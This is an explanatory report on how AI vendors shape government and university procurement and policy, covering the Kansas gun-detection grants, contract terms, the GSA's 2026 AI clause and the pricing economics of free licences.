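# How AI vendors influence procurement and policy in governments and universities

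## How public bodies buy AI and what counts as vendor influence

Governments, schools and universities buy most of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use. A vendor is a company that sells them AI products or services, whether it built the underlying model or resells another firm's. Procurement is the formal process a public body or university uses to decide what to buy, from whom and on what terms. Besides submitting offers, vendors suggest problems to solve, comment on requirements, advise committees, supply ready-made policies and train staff. These activities help shape the rules institutions follow when they choose, use and oversee the vendors' products. Institutions need some of this help, but some of it serves the vendor to the public's detriment, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart.

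### A purchase in Kansas

In February 2024 ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company whose software looks for visible guns in security-camera footage, demonstrated its product to a budget committee of the Kansas House of Representatives. It had hired four lobbyists in the state. Carpenter (2024), in *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts*, reported that the committee's chair had invited the company to an "informational" hearing, where rival firms had no turn to speak. An early draft of the school budget bill required districts to hire ZeroEyes to qualify for state grant money. The final text dropped the name but required, among other things, that the software have a patent, a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology and users in at least 30 states. According to Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, only ZeroEyes, which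 had promoted the criteria to legislators, met all of them.

Governor Laura Kelly struck out the wording in May 2024. She objected that it would turn the grants into a no-bid contract, one awarded without competition (Insurance Journal, 2024). A ZeroEyes co-founder said that legislators who wrote such criteria were doing their homework and making sure the technology was vetted, and the committee chair argued that student safety could not wait for ordinary bidding. The next year the legislature voted $10 million for a gun-detection programme open to competing bids. Three firms bid and ZeroEyes won, according to HPPR's *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* (2026).

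### The steps of a purchase

A public body's purchase of AI usually has eight steps, though buyers skip or merge some. The institution identifies a need, researches the market, tries out a product, writes its requirements, picks a supplier by competition or no-bid award, signs a contract, uses the system and decides whether to renew. A vendor can get involved at any step.

Most rules on fair competition apply only after a public body has decided what it needs. In Kansas, 188 school districts had asked the year before for a total of $14 million from $5 million in general safety grants, which they could spend on whatever they lacked. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security for a Maryland county and chairs a national council of such officials, told Lieb and Hanna that AI gun detection was "absolutely wonderful" but probably not what 95% of American schools needed most. He said it could crowd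 out things like door locks, shatter-resistant windows and communication systems. By late 2025, a state senator was complaining that the general grants were gone and the gun-detection money was the only option left (Carpenter, 2025, *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract*).

In *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, Sinha (2025) argues that a state should consult the public about a problem, compare ways of solving it and only then define a vendor's job, but that vendors now tend to arrive with the problem already defined. His main example is digital identity. Governments wanted to give people legal identity and deliver welfare. Privacy-preserving designs could have done both, but many governments bought systems that exclude people and enable surveillance. The essay does not measure how often vendors define the problem first.

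Buyers use market research to learn what products exist and what they cost. The Kansas committee got its price from the seller, which quoted $8.5 million a year to watch 25 cameras in each of 1,300 school buildings, or $15.2 million to watch 50 in each. Omnilert, a competitor that was not present, said open bidding would lower the price per camera.

Pilots let a buyer test a product before committing to it, but they can also bring the product into use without a purchase. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It reported in *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* that agencies often get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships or new features in software they already have. None of these has to go through procurement. Tech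 Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* lists who should review systems that arrive this way among the questions local governments have yet to answer.

The public body then writes its requirements and chooses a supplier. A requirement copied from one vendor's brochure can decide the award before any bid arrives. Central buying makes these decisions more important, since one agency may now negotiate for every department, leaving a vendor fewer people to persuade. Under the Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*, the state selects the vendor, and a school that wins a grant must arrange its invoice with that vendor. The contract then sets what the buyer may inspect, change and keep.

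A vendor may keep making decisions after its product is in use. When ZeroEyes' software flags a gun, the company's staff judge whether the threat is real before alerting the school or the police. The vendor may also hold the evidence on how well the product works. The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025) reported that the state's tender required a true-positive rate of at least 90% and no more than 5% false positives, while ZeroEyes declined to publish how often its alerts are false. The company may have shown the state figures that it keeps from the public, but parents and rivals cannot check them.

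Renewal comes when the initial funding runs out. In Kansas, state funding ends with the 2026 fiscal year, after which a district must pay to keep the software. By then its cameras and emergency drills may depend on one supplier, which would make switching expensive, slow and disruptive.

### Why buying AI also sets policy

Governments acquire most of their AI tools from outside vendors, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in the first empirical study of how US cities' procurement practices shape decisions about AI. An earlier version of the study, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), cites a US senator's statement that commercial vendors supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies, and expert estimates that the share is higher in states and cities. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI between 2022 and 2024, according to the Open Contracting Partnership,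 and British government contracts for AI reached £573 million in the first eight months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

When a government buys software that sorts people, it can change how it treats them. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) illustrate this in *Procurement as Policy* with a criminal case from Wisconsin, where courts used COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. A defendant named Loomis challenged its role in his sentence. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about this and concluded that Wisconsin had left the decision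 to the vendor. A missing record is weaker evidence than a document would be, but the courts also could not find out how COMPAS accounted for gender.

Their general argument is that buying a machine-learning system can set policy with no public draft, no stated reasons and no factual record. Whoever designs the system has to choose what it optimises, which outcome it predicts, what data it learns from, how it trades false alarms against misses and how staff see the result. These choices settle questions that officials used to settle themselves, by rule or case by case. A US federal agency that settled them by rule would normally have to publish a draft and invite comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from that duty. Procurement law has its own safeguards, but they protect price, fair bidding and competition, and usually only a losing bidder can go to court. If the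 system keeps learning, the policy can change again after the contract is signed.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking. They propose expert teams inside government, impact assessments, public consultation and "contestable" designs that expose built-in values so that staff can question them. Their examples are mostly systems that score or classify people, so their argument applies less directly to much of what governments buy today. The Open Contracting Partnership found that buyers currently prefer off-the-shelf licences for lower-risk work such as drafting text and managing documents. With a general writing assistant, policy depends more on which tasks officials give it and what guidance they follow. The Partnership also cites polling in which over 60% of public servants had experimented with AI but only 35% had received any guidance on it, which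 gives vendors ample opportunity to advise them.

The state also writes and enforces the laws that bind the companies it buys from. Its roles as customer and regulator can support each other, because a large buyer can demand testing or disclosure that no statute requires. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls procurement a regulatory lever that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. The roles can also conflict, because a buyer that has publicly praised a product and built a service on it has reasons not to look hard for its faults. In Kansas, the attorney general has both roles, since he is the state's chief law enforcement officer and also runs the gun-detection programme and promotes it to schools.

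### Selling, expertise, undue influence and capture

Ordinary selling means pitches, demonstrations, price offers and bids that a company makes openly as a seller. Useful expertise is information that a buyer needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as how a model fails or what it costs to run. Influence becomes undue when a vendor shapes a decision through a channel that rivals, the public or the buyer's own reviewers cannot see or respond to. Capture is a lasting shift in public decisions towards the industry's interest and away from the public's.

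A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed valuable help with points that suited their employer. The staffer was interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which studies industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. This excludes bad policies that no company sought and good policies won by lobbying.

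Wei and colleagues sort the mechanisms into direct ones, which act on policymakers, and indirect ones, which act on people and bodies that policymakers listen to. The table gives their categories and, where they report it, the number of interviews out of 17 in which experts named a channel as important. The last column applies the categories to purchasing, which the interviews did not cover.

| Category | Channels (interviews naming them) | Possible form in a purchase |
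|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (13), procedural obstruction (1) | Lobbying, private demonstrations, delay of a rule the vendor dislikes |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts (4), moves between government and industry jobs | Free licences, a job offer to the official who ran the tender |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting (15), information management (9), information overload (1) | Defining the need, withholding error rates |
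| Cultural capture | Status (7), group identity, personal networks | Deference to the vendor's engineers |
| Indirect capture | Academia (10), media (7), private regulators, public relations | Research funding, work on technical standards |

Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, and it can happen without any pressure. Some cited voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as announcements that set the terms for later regulation. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

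The counts should be read with some caution because they come from a non-random sample, interviewed in January and February 2024. It consisted of two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from US civil society and four from European and British organisations. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each person a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so the counts reflect informed opinion about the listed mechanisms. Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it was.

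In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues checked 100 news articles about four events (the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits) for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 instances. The most common were narratives that regulation holds back innovation, and breaches or contentious interpretations of existing law. The method shows which tactics the press reports but not how often they worked, and other events might have given a different mix.

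People also disagree about whether capture leads to more regulation or less. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on that tradition to argue against new laws written for AI, on the grounds that the largest technology companies would shape them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed instead feared weak rules or none. Companies also make accusations of capture, sometimes when it suits them, so an accusation alone is weak evidence.

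### A ladder of evidence

Claims about vendor influence range from the trivial to the very serious, and the same few facts often have to support all of them. It helps to ask how far the evidence goes:

1. **Participation.** The vendor took part: it met officials, commented on a draft or sat on a committee.
2. **Access.** It had an opportunity that rivals, critics or the public lacked.
3. **Match.** Its wording or its known preference appears in the result.
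4. **Difference.** The result would have been different without it.

The ladder measures influence, not whether that influence did harm. A vendor that talks a ministry out of an unworkable requirement has influenced it for the better. Showing capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, requires proof that the vendor made a difference and a separate judgement that the public was worse off as a result.

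Most published evidence, such as lobbying registers and committee lists, shows that a vendor took part or had access. Stronger evidence shows a match between what the vendor proposed and what the public body adopted. But a match can have innocent explanations, since both may have copied an industry standard, or the vendor may have been right.

Kansas offers more evidence of vendor influence than most cases. The company took part through lobbyists and had access through a hearing without rivals. There is also evidence of a match, because Carpenter traced the features in the 2024 criteria to the company's presentation or its marketing. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2381* (2025) then repeated several of those features, including the anti-terrorism designation and a ban on third-party or open-source data in the software's development, although the money came through a separate budget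 law.

The evidence that ZeroEyes influenced the choice of supplier is weak, because the company also won when the state invited bids, although Omnilert, the rival that had objected most publicly, did not bid. There is stronger evidence that ZeroEyes influenced the decision to create the programme. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Office of the Attorney General* (2025) lists no request for the money from the attorney general's office, which now runs the programme. The House added $7 million, the Senate deleted it, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on $10 million. Carpenter's reporting traces the idea to the company's 2024 pitch, though legislators worried about school shootings might have reached it by themselves.

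To settle such a question, an investigator would need records that few buyers keep or publish. The most useful would be a statement of need written before the vendor's first contact. Dated drafts from before and after the vendor's comments, with the official's reasons for each change, would also help, as would rescoring the bids without the disputed criterion. Comparing similar buyers could also provide some evidence. Legislators in Colorado and Wisconsin removed the anti-terrorism designation from their gun-detection bills, while Michigan and Utah enacted it, so a study of who later won contracts in each state could test how much the clause affected the outcome.

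For a 2018 study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could provide both its algorithm and details of how it was developed, and most had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve.

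## Writing the requirements, choosing the supplier and setting the contract terms

### How a requirement comes to fit one product

In Kansas, an early draft of the school budget bill named one company, and the final text listed features that only that company had. Most narrow requirements are less deliberate. An official who has never bought a certain kind of AI must describe it in writing, and the most complete description available usually comes from a company that sells it.

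Vendors brief agencies before a tender (the formal invitation to bid) exists. Procurement rules generally allow this, because officials who do not know the market write poor requirements. Problems arise when only one vendor gives a briefing, or when the official writes down how that vendor's product works instead of what the agency needs done. A requirement that software flag a visible gun within a few seconds describes a result that several firms could compete to deliver. The Kansas criteria included two items that describe how one firm built its product: a patent and, in the 2025 bill, development without third-party or open-source data.

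A feature list copied from a vendor's brochure can leave only one eligible bidder, even when each item is sensible. Suppose ten firms sell similar software, and each product has an independent 50% chance of including each of six features. Any one firm then has a one in 64 chance of offering all six. If the list came from one firm's brochure, there is an 87% chance that none of the other nine can bid. Real features tend to come in bundles, which makes the effect weaker.

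A pilot narrows requirements more slowly. Over some months the vendor learns the agency's data and routines, staff get used to one interface, and technicians connect the product to other systems. When the agency later writes a tender, it may reasonably ask for software that works with its current setup and can start within weeks. The pilot's supplier already meets both conditions at no extra cost. Avoiding a switch saves money, so the buyer cannot ignore this advantage, but it can run pilots with two suppliers or share the results with all bidders. Early contacts between vendor and buyer can also cast doubt on a tender afterwards, as they did on the Los Angeles school district's purchase of iPads in 2013.

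Buyers sometimes skip competition. US federal law allows this in several situations, including when only one responsible source can meet the agency's need. The agency must write a justification that describes the need, explains why other suppliers are unsuitable and records how it looked for them. States, cities and public universities have similar rules. California State University, for example, bought ChatGPT from OpenAI on a no-bid contract.

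Vendors often support a no-bid award by supplying a letter declaring that nobody else makes or sells the product. For software this is nearly always true, since the developer owns it. But the agency's justification is supposed to address whether another product could do the job. That depends on how the agency defined its need, and the same officials usually define the need and write the justification. A no-bid award also leaves no losing bidder to challenge it in court.

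### Warning signs in procurement records

Researchers who study corruption, among them Mihály Fazekas and his colleagues, calculate warning signs from published procurement records. The most common is the share of competitive tenders that attract a single bid. Researchers calculate this share for each agency or type of product and compare it with the share for similar buyers. A high share may mean that other firms saw no chance of winning, but it may also mean that few firms sell the product, that the contract is too small to be worth a bid, or that the buyer has a reputation for paying late. New kinds of AI often have few sellers, so single bids are weaker evidence of corruption there than in road building or office cleaning.

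The bidding window is the number of days between the publication of a tender and its deadline. European Union law sets a general minimum of 35 days for open tenders, with shorter periods for electronic bids and urgent cases. A very short window favours a firm that knew about the tender in advance, but officials also shorten windows because money expires at the end of the budget year or because the purchase is simple. A long window doesn't prove that the competition was fair, since a vendor that helped write the requirements may have had months of notice.

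Researchers can also compare requirements with products, by counting how many products on the market meet every condition or by using software to find wording that a tender shares with a brochure. This method comes closest to observing the process described above, but it needs the full text of tenders and good information about rival products, which few procurement databases hold. Lieb and Hanna compared the gun-detection criteria with products by hand. Vendors also rewrite their brochures to match what buyers ask for, so researchers need to check which text came first.

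At most, these signs can establish a match, the third step on the ladder of evidence. They also miss whatever happened before the tender. The later Kansas tender drew three bids, so a count of single-bid tenders would not flag it, but the legislature had already decided to fund gun detection and not door locks. Bid counts can also mislead when resellers take part, because five bids may all offer the same company's model. The signs are most useful for choosing which files an auditor should read.

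### What is known about AI purchases

Governments acquire much of their AI without writing requirements, through the free pilots, grants and added features that the Open Contracting Partnership heard about in its interviews. The organisation also found a gap between the central teams that manage licences and the individual agencies that decide how to use the tools, though central buying can save effort and help systems work together. In its guide for buyers, *Buying AI*, the organisation concluded that procurement has a limited role where central offices buy off-the-shelf licences, and it warned that some vendors exaggerate what their AI can do. These findings come from conversations, and the organisation has not published what share of purchases takes each route.

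Johnson and colleagues reached a similar result in seven American cities, where they interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases. They found that purchasing rules and habits, some decades old, determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that AI often does not go through conventional procurement at all. City staff then have no natural opportunity to question the vendor. These cities are probably more careful than average, since their staff were willing to discuss the subject.

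The British public sector awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, about twice the value of the year before, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*. The American figure of $5.6 billion covers only federal agencies and ends in 2024, so the two cannot be compared directly. Both totals also depend on what counts as an AI contract. Free pilots add nothing to them, and a large software contract with a few AI features may count in full.

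The same difficulty affects the figures on concentration. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) cites another source that puts Microsoft's AI contracts with British public bodies at more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times those of Palantir, the second-largest supplier. Microsoft also sells office software and cloud hosting, so its lead depends partly on how the original count separated these from AI. A strong position for Microsoft is plausible however the contracts were counted, because a council that already runs its software can switch on an AI assistant without looking for a new supplier.

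Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and specialists in Britain between June and August 2025, mainly about local government and services for children with special educational needs. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers take feedback but may not act on it promptly. Another said a few specialist providers dominate the local authority market, add their own AI to their products and charge councils to use it. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and referrals, so the interviews are evidence that the problem exists but not of how many councils have it.

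In the United States, cooperative purchasing can spread one vendor's terms widely. One state runs a competition and negotiates a contract, which other states and local governments can then use without running their own competition. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, examined a collection of 621 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, published in 2023. More than four in five came through the cooperative programme of the state procurement officials' national association. The ten largest vendors held contracts with a potential value of more than $715 million. A vendor that shapes the first contract may therefore not need to persuade anyone else. The collection predates most purchases of chatbots and writing assistants, for which the pattern may differ.

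These contracts lock buyers in partly through their length, which averaged seven years and sometimes reached ten or more. Kim and Kesari find that governments often respond to a failed system by signing a longer contract with a better-known firm. Michigan's unemployment agency bought a system called MiDAS in 2013, and over the next two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The state replaced it in 2022 under a ten-year contract with Deloitte worth about $78 million. According to Kim and Kesari, neither contract had meaningful provisions for bias testing, transparency about the algorithm or independent audits.

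### Who writes the terms

A company that sells the same AI product to thousands of customers has standard terms of service, and an agency that buys a few licences usually accepts them. These terms typically cover what users may do with the product, what the company may do with their data, when it may change or withdraw a model, and how much it will pay if something goes wrong. The agency can negotiate, but a small one has little to offer in return. A company that resells someone else's model may also be unable to change the terms.

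Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 public AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate, such as clauses on liability or natural disasters, made up 77%. Transparency provisions, including audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity provisions 3.0%, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4%. These percentages do not measure how strong the clauses are, and one strong audit right can matter more than twenty vague ones. They also do not show who drafted each provision, and states have plenty of boilerplate of their own. They do suggest that buyers mostly use contracts made for ordinary goods and services.

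Omissions from a contract can limit the buyer for years. Brauneis and Goodman requested records about governments' predictive programs, before governments bought general-purpose chatbots, and got a poor response. They concluded that agencies had not created suitable records or insisted that vendors disclose enough, and that vendors had claimed trade secrets. Kim and Kesari also describe an Idaho state agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret.

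Universities and colleges face similar limits. Many buy early warning systems that predict which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Theatre* that vendors' contracts generally bar the institution from seeing or changing the model, so it can only adjust the scores. They tested what such adjustments can achieve, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a research model that they treated as if a vendor had locked it.

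The six methods the researchers tried moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size as the sign of disadvantage. Some measures on a college's dashboard could improve while struggling students in small groups still received no call from an adviser. The researchers simulated the restrictions at one college, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Even with full access, no method can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once when groups have different success rates. But a college with access to the model could at least find out which design choices caused a disparity.

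### The clause GSA wrote in 2026

A buyer as large as the US federal government can write its own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI, soon after the government split with Anthropic in a dispute over whether the company could restrict lawful uses of its models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the split a "very public breakup".

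The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), favoured the buyer on almost every point. Vendors would have to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not refuse requests on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies. The government would own its data and any customised versions, and vendors could not train models on that data. To prevent lock-in, vendors would have to provide tools for exporting data in open formats. They would also have to let the government run its own tests at any time. The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms.

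GSA had allowed two weeks for comments. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that it extended the deadline to 3 April after companies asked for more time, and that it dropped plans to add the clause to its main contracts that spring. In June it published a much revised draft and asked for comments again. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions. GSA held a public listening session in July and had received more than 75 written comments by August. It adopted the final text at the end of September, effective 19 October. The table compares the three versions on seven issues. "LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

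| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Government purchases of LLM tools, including document and productivity tools, but not contractors' internal use |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must "maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models or open-source components |
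| Neutrality | Truthful and nonpartisan, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Same principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual accuracy |
| Vendor's own content | No explicit protection | Protected if it existed before the contract | Also protected if developed independently of the contract |
| Other firms in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties only for subcontractors that handle government data |
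| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

Companies disagreed about who should carry the duties, and each tended to argue that it should not. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, argued that firms which release open models never see government data and should not have to safeguard it. Palantir, whose platform runs other firms' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports both objections. BSA, the software industry's association, wanted the clause limited to developers of LLMs.

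The most detailed requests came from an association of firms that sell to the federal government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) set GSA's wording beside its own proposals. It explained that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model, so they cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, prevent the developer's staff from reviewing content or obtain information the developer withholds. The Coalition therefore asked for protection from liability whenever a model company refused to change its standard terms. Its argument implies that a few model developers can set terms that neither the reseller nor the government customer can alter.

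GSA's changes partly matched these requests. The Coalition asked GSA to protect material that contractors develop independently after signing, and to leave out tools that contractors use only internally. GSA did both (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026; Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Nvidia had written that obligations should follow the data, and among subcontractors, GSA imposed duties only on those that handle government data. The Coalition also asked GSA to exempt AI features embedded in commercial products, but GSA expressly included document and productivity tools. GSA refused to let vendors' terms override the clause and gave itself a broader right to suspend a product. It exempted fully open models but not those whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) without the code and data, although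 more than 230 companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models.

Suggestions from people other than sellers also appeared in the text. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for information that could reveal how the government works, such as patterns in its use of a model. GSA adopted a similar definition.

This is unusually good evidence of influence because GSA published dated drafts before and after the comments, vendors put their proposed wording on the public record, and a GSA spokesperson said that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback". However, GSA has not given the reason for each change and has said that it does not expect to publish a line-by-line account. Some changes, such as the protection for independent work, seem hard to explain without the comments. Others, such as dropping the total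 ban on foreign components, may have come about because GSA's own staff saw that open-source software made the ban unworkable.

The most important change came between March and June, when GSA removed the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Both had been among contractors' main practical concerns, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The public arguably lost by this, because elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful uses of a tool are acceptable. One can also argue that the public benefited, since a vendor's restrictions protect people from lawful but harmful uses and a ban on refusals might have forced vendors to remove safety measures. The change benefits every vendor with a usage policy, including Anthropic, so the benefit to one company is not evidence that this company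 obtained it.

The June draft also freed vendors from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets. That more clearly weakens oversight, although GSA kept the right to test models itself, which may matter more for a chatbot than reading its code. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier commenters were relieved after the final text appeared but still worried about how it would work.

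### How comments reach officials

GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will bring another round of public comments, and companies have the staff to submit long ones. Legal scholars have warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it.

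Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited and sorted the commenters by type. Among comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

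This conclusion is limited because a citation shows that someone supplied evidence, but not that an official used it. A company's most useful contribution may also be replacement wording, like the Coalition's, which needs no citations. The researchers excluded attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. The result also does not cover meetings, demonstrations and briefings outside the docket.

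Earlier research on whether comments change rules is mixed, according to Tran and colleagues. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influence final rules more than others do. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the time when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged. Agencies often cite comments to reject them, partly to protect the rule in court. A long discussion of a company's comment in an official document is therefore weak evidence of influence. Comparing successive drafts gives better evidence, but most AI purchases have no published drafts to compare.

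### Asking sellers and checking their answers

Defenders of vendor involvement reply that buyers lack expertise and have to ask the people who make the product. The GSA case supports them, because GSA drafted its clause as though contractors controlled the models they supplied, and sellers explained that most did not. Local buyers are in an even weaker position. In Britain, people with a background in digital technology or data make up only 2% of the local public sector workforce, compared with 6% of the public sector as a whole, according to government figures that an interviewee cited to Lyu and colleagues.

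Some buyers have set up their own review of AI purchases. In San José, California, a city department that wants to buy AI sends its request to the Digital Privacy Office, which first judges the risk. Low-risk requests go ahead. For high-risk requests, the office does an impact assessment, and the vendor must fill in a fact sheet on the system, including its training data, test results and update procedures. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers, and the city then tests the system and monitors it in use. Kim and Kesari report that the office has no budget line of its own and works with existing staff. Colorado's information technology office assesses the risk of every proposed use of generative AI.

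San José still depends on vendors for most of the facts, but city staff choose the questions and someone other than the seller checks the answers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José launched in 2023 and that shares the fact sheet, keeps vendors off its procurement committee. This answers the claim that officials cannot set terms without sellers present, at least for cities like San José, which is in the middle of Silicon Valley. But Kim and Kesari do not report how often the city's reviews changed a purchase or caught a fault that the vendor had missed or concealed.

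Smaller buyers may find the model hard to copy. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said best practice was only for councils "with a certain amount of capacity". Before buying AI, some British councils use a checklist from the Local Government Association, which represents them. Others work with universities, whose researchers can test products and have none to sell. Kim and Kesari propose that American states write model clauses together through the same cooperative system that now spreads weak contracts. They estimate that a working group could finish this within 12 months. A small town would then get audit rights and testing duties that it could not have negotiated itself, provided the states had staff able to judge vendors' claims.

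## Free and near-free licences

Vendors often let public bodies use AI products free, or almost free, for a limited time. US federal buyers can place very small orders without comparing sellers, so a low price can let a department give its whole staff a chatbot with less paperwork than a larger order would need. A free year can also shape the next tender, the way a pilot does.

Free offers can also be useful, because trying a product costs less than signing a bad contract for it. The long-run cost of an offer depends largely on how hard it is to stop using the product afterwards.

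### How switching costs shape prices

The economist Paul Klemperer analysed this problem in the 1980s, and he and Joseph Farrell later reviewed the research that followed. A switching cost is the money, time and disruption it takes for a buyer to move to another supplier. The simplest model has two years, several identical sellers and a buyer that needs the product in both years. Each seller spends *c* per year to supply the product, and the buyer's switching cost is *s*. A dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today, where the discount factor *d* is slightly below 1.

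The reasoning starts with the second year and works backwards:

1. In the second year, the buyer already uses one seller's product. Rivals lose money if they charge less than *c*, so switching would cost the buyer at least *c* + *s*.
2. The current seller can charge up to *c* + *s* without losing the buyer, which gives it a profit of *s*.
3. In the first year, every seller knows that winning the buyer brings a profit of *s* a year later. That profit is worth *d* × *s* today.
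4. Sellers undercut each other until the first year's loss uses up the later profit. The first price falls to *c* − *d* × *s*.

Suppose *c* is 100, *s* is 60 and *d* is 0.9. The first price is 100 − 54 = 46, and the second is 160. In today's money, the buyer pays 46 + 0.9 × 160 = 190. Paying cost in both years would come to the same amount, 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The first-year discount offsets the later markup, so a buyer that plans for both years loses nothing by accepting the cheap offer.

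A buyer that budgets one year at a time can end up paying more. Suppose a smaller firm can supply the product for 90 a year and offers that price for both years, because it cannot afford a loss at the start. Its offer costs 90 + 0.9 × 90 = 171 in total. A buyer that compares only first-year prices will choose 46 over 90, pay 19 more over the two years and need 114 more in its second budget than in its first. Many federal agencies budget in roughly this way, since Congress gives them most of their operating money a year at a time.

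Even a careful buyer can lose when the first price reaches zero. If *s* is 150, the formula gives a first price of −35, so the seller would pay the buyer 35 to take the product. If sellers stop at zero instead, the buyer pays nothing at first and 250 later, a discounted total of 225, which is 35 more than cost. Sellers may make up the difference with free installation, training or engineers, which are worth something to the buyer but can also make the product harder to replace.

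Regular competition limits the later price. If the buyer reopens its choice every year, with no known final year, and rivals keep offering new customers a first year at 46, leaving costs the buyer 46 plus the switching cost of 60. The current seller can therefore charge no more than 106. This limit no longer holds if the buyer stops inviting rivals.

### The federal deals

Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates one agreement with a company, and federal agencies can then order on those terms. In August 2025 it announced three such agreements for AI within about two weeks. OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year (GSA, 2025). Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per agency for up to a year, and GSA also opened that deal to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency for a package that, according to GSA, included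 search, image and video generation, and tools for staff to build their own AI agents.

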